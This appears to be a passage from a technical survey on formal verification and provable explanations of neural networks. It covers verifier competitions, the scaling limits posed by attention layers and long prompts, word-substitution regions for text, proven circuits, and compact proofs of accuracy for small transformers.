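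An annual competition tests how fast verifiers are and how large a problem they can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues) describes the next round, held in Lisbon. A verifier that does well in the competition may still be unable to produce explanations, because a competition problem requires checking one property, while an explanation may need hundreds of such checks. For example, exact explanation methods failed on ResNet-2B, which is a competition network.

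### Depth, attention and long inputs

According to De Palma and colleagues, the difficulty of a check depends mainly on the number of non-linear units rather than parameters. Depth matters too, because the ranges that a verifier passes through a network become less accurate with each layer. On ResNet-2B, FAME's first round freed only 5.5 pixels on average. If each layer doubled the excess width of the ranges, the excess would grow 128-fold over seven layers and about 10²⁹-fold over GPT-3's 96 layers.

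Language models also have attention layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), an attention layer scores the tokens up to that point, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take an average. Each score is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input. A verifier can split a ReLU unit into two cases, on and off, and the unit is linear in each. Such a product can't be split into linear cases, so the verifier has to use upper and lower bounds, which may be too loose. For example, if both factors are the same number between −1 and 1, their product is between 0 and 1, but multiplying the two ranges gives −1 to 1. De Palma and colleagues tested only ReLU networks without attention, and write that verifiers have to improve before their method can scale to other architectures.

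Longer inputs require more computation. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens and represented each one as 12,288 numbers, so a verifier would have to track about 25 million input values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 colour photograph. The deletion algorithm also needs one check per token. De Palma and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per check. At that rate, a prompt of 2,048 tokens could take 34 hours and a document of 100,000 tokens could take 69 days. Checking tokens in batches would help only if most of them could be freed.

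### Text has no natural ε

A brightness shift of 2/255 is two steps on an ordinary image scale, but word changes have no similar unit. La Malfa and colleagues therefore had to choose which word replacements to allow when they explained classifiers of film reviews and tweets. The classifiers were fully connected and convolutional networks, and the texts had at most 100 words.

One of their regions is a box around a word's nearest neighbours in the space where the network represents words. The box makes verification faster, but it can include words that the analyst didn't mean to allow. Suppose the space has two dimensions, with "good" at (1, 1), "great" at (3, 1) and "fine" at (1, 3). The smallest box around them runs from 1 to 3 in both directions. If "awful" is at (3, 3), it is in the box even though it is further from "good" than the other two words are, so the proof has to hold for "awful"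 too. Most points in the box aren't words, so a counterexample may not correspond to any text that a person could write.

Listing the permitted replacements avoids this, but ten options for each of 20 free words give 10²⁰ possible texts, too many to test one by one. *FAME* suggests giving each possible value of a discrete feature its own yes-or-no input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each position would need 50,000 inputs, and if these vary independently, a position can contain several tokens at once or none.

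These regions also keep the number and order of the words fixed. A proof about a loan application would not cover a paraphrase that reorders the facts, or the same application with an extra sentence.

Within these limits, La Malfa and colleagues could find minimum explanations. One of their two algorithms uses the fact that every sufficient explanation must contain at least one of the words changed in each counterexample. For the review "a truly dull film", the algorithm starts with the empty set, and the verifier finds a counterexample that changes "dull" and "film". The algorithm next tries {film}, and the verifier finds a counterexample that changes only "dull". It then tries {dull}, which the verifier proves sufficient. This explanation is minimum because every sufficient explanation must include "dull".

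A counterexample that changes all four words would have given the program almost no information. Such counterexamples often hampered the algorithm, so the researchers added a search for ones that change only a few words.

Wu and colleagues later explained a classifier's predictions for film reviews of more than 500 tokens, and Bassan, Elboher and colleagues extended their faster method, which merges hidden units, to language tasks. But a classifier that gives a review one of two labels is much simpler than a model that writes an answer.

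### What counts as the same answer?

The definition of a sufficient explanation requires the label to stay the same, so it applies directly to a language model that has to answer "approve" or "refuse", since that model is a classifier. When a model writes a paragraph instead, someone has to decide which differences between paragraphs count as a different answer.

Requiring exactly the same text would be too strict, because an altered prompt that led the model to write "so" instead of "therefore" would count as a counterexample. The explanation would then probably have to include almost the whole prompt. Comparing only the first token would be too weak a test, since two answers that begin with "The" can differ in everything that follows.

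A second program could check whether two answers have the same meaning, or whether an answer is harmful. The verifier would then have to analyse both programs together, and the second program's mistakes could make the proof wrong. If that program missed a dangerous instruction in an altered answer, the verifier could "prove" that the answer was still safe.

The model also generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an early change can affect everything that follows, as it can for a robot controller. Many systems pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. An overseer could turn the randomness off for the proof, but the proof would then apply to a different system from the one people use.

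### Proofs about a network's parts

Other researchers try to prove which parts of a network produce its behaviour. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. A circuit is a set of internal components, such as hidden units, that is supposed to account for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by holding everything outside it constant and checking that the network's output hardly changes on a sample of inputs.

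Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. Write f_C for the network with everything outside the circuit C fixed. The circuit passes when

the distance between f_C(z) and f(z) is at most δ for every z in R,

where R combines small regions around a batch of inputs. To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and a verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. The table compares circuits they found by sampling with circuits they found by proof, over 100 batches for each task. Circuits for digits consist of hidden units, and the others consist of filters, each of which detects one pattern across the image.

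| Task | Size, sampling | Held throughout R, sampling | Size, proof | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The proven circuits are only slightly larger than those found by sampling, so the guarantee mainly requires extra computing time. Sampling took less than a second. The networks were small image models of the kind that verifiers handle in competitions, and the researchers acknowledge that current verifiers remain limited on state-of-the-art models.

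Hadad and colleagues also found that the deletion algorithm can leave unnecessary components in a circuit. This is because adding a component to a working circuit can break it, whereas fixing more input features never makes a sufficient explanation insufficient. Suppose a circuit contains one useful unit and two others whose effects cancel out. Removing either of the two breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working. The algorithm could therefore stop at three units when one is enough.

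They show that this problem disappears under a stronger test, which lets the parts outside the circuit take any values they could reach over a large enough region instead of holding them constant. The result also requires that the network could reach every combination of those values.

A proven circuit can show an auditor where in a network to look, but showing which facts about an applicant led to a refusal takes a different kind of proof.

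### Shorter proofs, weaker claims

One can also prove how often a model is right, instead of explaining its predictions. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. Each has one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters, so GPT-3 is about 21 million times larger.

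The researchers first worked out how the models do the task. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, then copies the number that receives the most attention. The researchers used this knowledge to write proofs of different lengths. The table gives the accuracy that each proof guarantees over all 16.8 million possible inputs, averaged over the 151 models.

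| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. For example, to cover the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30, it checks sequences that combine 50 and 30 with either 12 or 7, but not with both. The researchers prove that if the model is right on all of those, it is also right on the original sequence.

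The shorter proofs lose much more because they add up the worst cases for each part of the model, even when those cases can't occur together. Suppose one part lowers the right answer's score by up to 10 points when the last number is even, and another part does the same when it is odd. The score can really drop by at most 10 points, but a proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for 20. The correction in the third row of the table reduces this kind of error.

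Gross and colleagues think such errors may be a serious obstacle for larger models. When they simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up. If so, anyone writing a proof must either calculate everything or assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way.

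A proof of this kind can take a feasible number of operations for a large model and still not apply to it. The length of the second proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary and the square of the input length. For GPT-3, with about 50,000 tokens and 2,048 positions, the proof would take very roughly 10²¹ operations, far fewer than training the model took. But the argument works only for a single attention layer and a task with a known right answer. Nobody can write down the right answer to every legal or medical question in the form that such a proof needs.

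### Will verifiers catch up?

Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve, and past progress gives some support for this. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues explained networks with at most 20 hidden units and about 16,000 parameters. CNN-7 has about 1,000 times as many parameters.

Language models grew faster, from 117 million parameters in OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018 to about a trillion in Kimi K2, more than 8,000 times as many. The comparison also overstates the verifiers' progress, because the explanations from 2018 were minimal and held for any values of the free features, while those for CNN-7 hold only for limited changes and may contain many unnecessary pixels.

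Verifiers could still become able to handle networks that don't need to grow, such as a controller with a few sensors. Developers can also make formal explanations easier to compute by training a network for verification or choosing an additive model. The gap between the networks verifiers can handle and the largest language models has widened, and these results give no sign that it will close soon.

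Even a perfect verifier might return explanations too large to use. *FAME* cites evidence that on complex tasks such as ImageNet classification, even networks trained for robustness may be provably stable only when a few pixels change. If a network is that unstable, its minimal explanations will be very large, no matter how fast the verifier runs.

For now, someone overseeing a language model has to rely on sampling. A program can randomly alter the prompt while keeping chosen facts fixed, and count how often an answer such as "refuse" stays the same. As with smaller networks, the result depends on how the program alters the prompts, and sampling can miss rare exceptions.

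A fixed set of recorded prompts, as in the average explanations that Bassan, Huang and Katz studied, would work less well because two long prompts rarely have the same words in the same places. Once the program fixes more than a few words, only the original prompt may still match, and almost any set of words will then appear sufficient.
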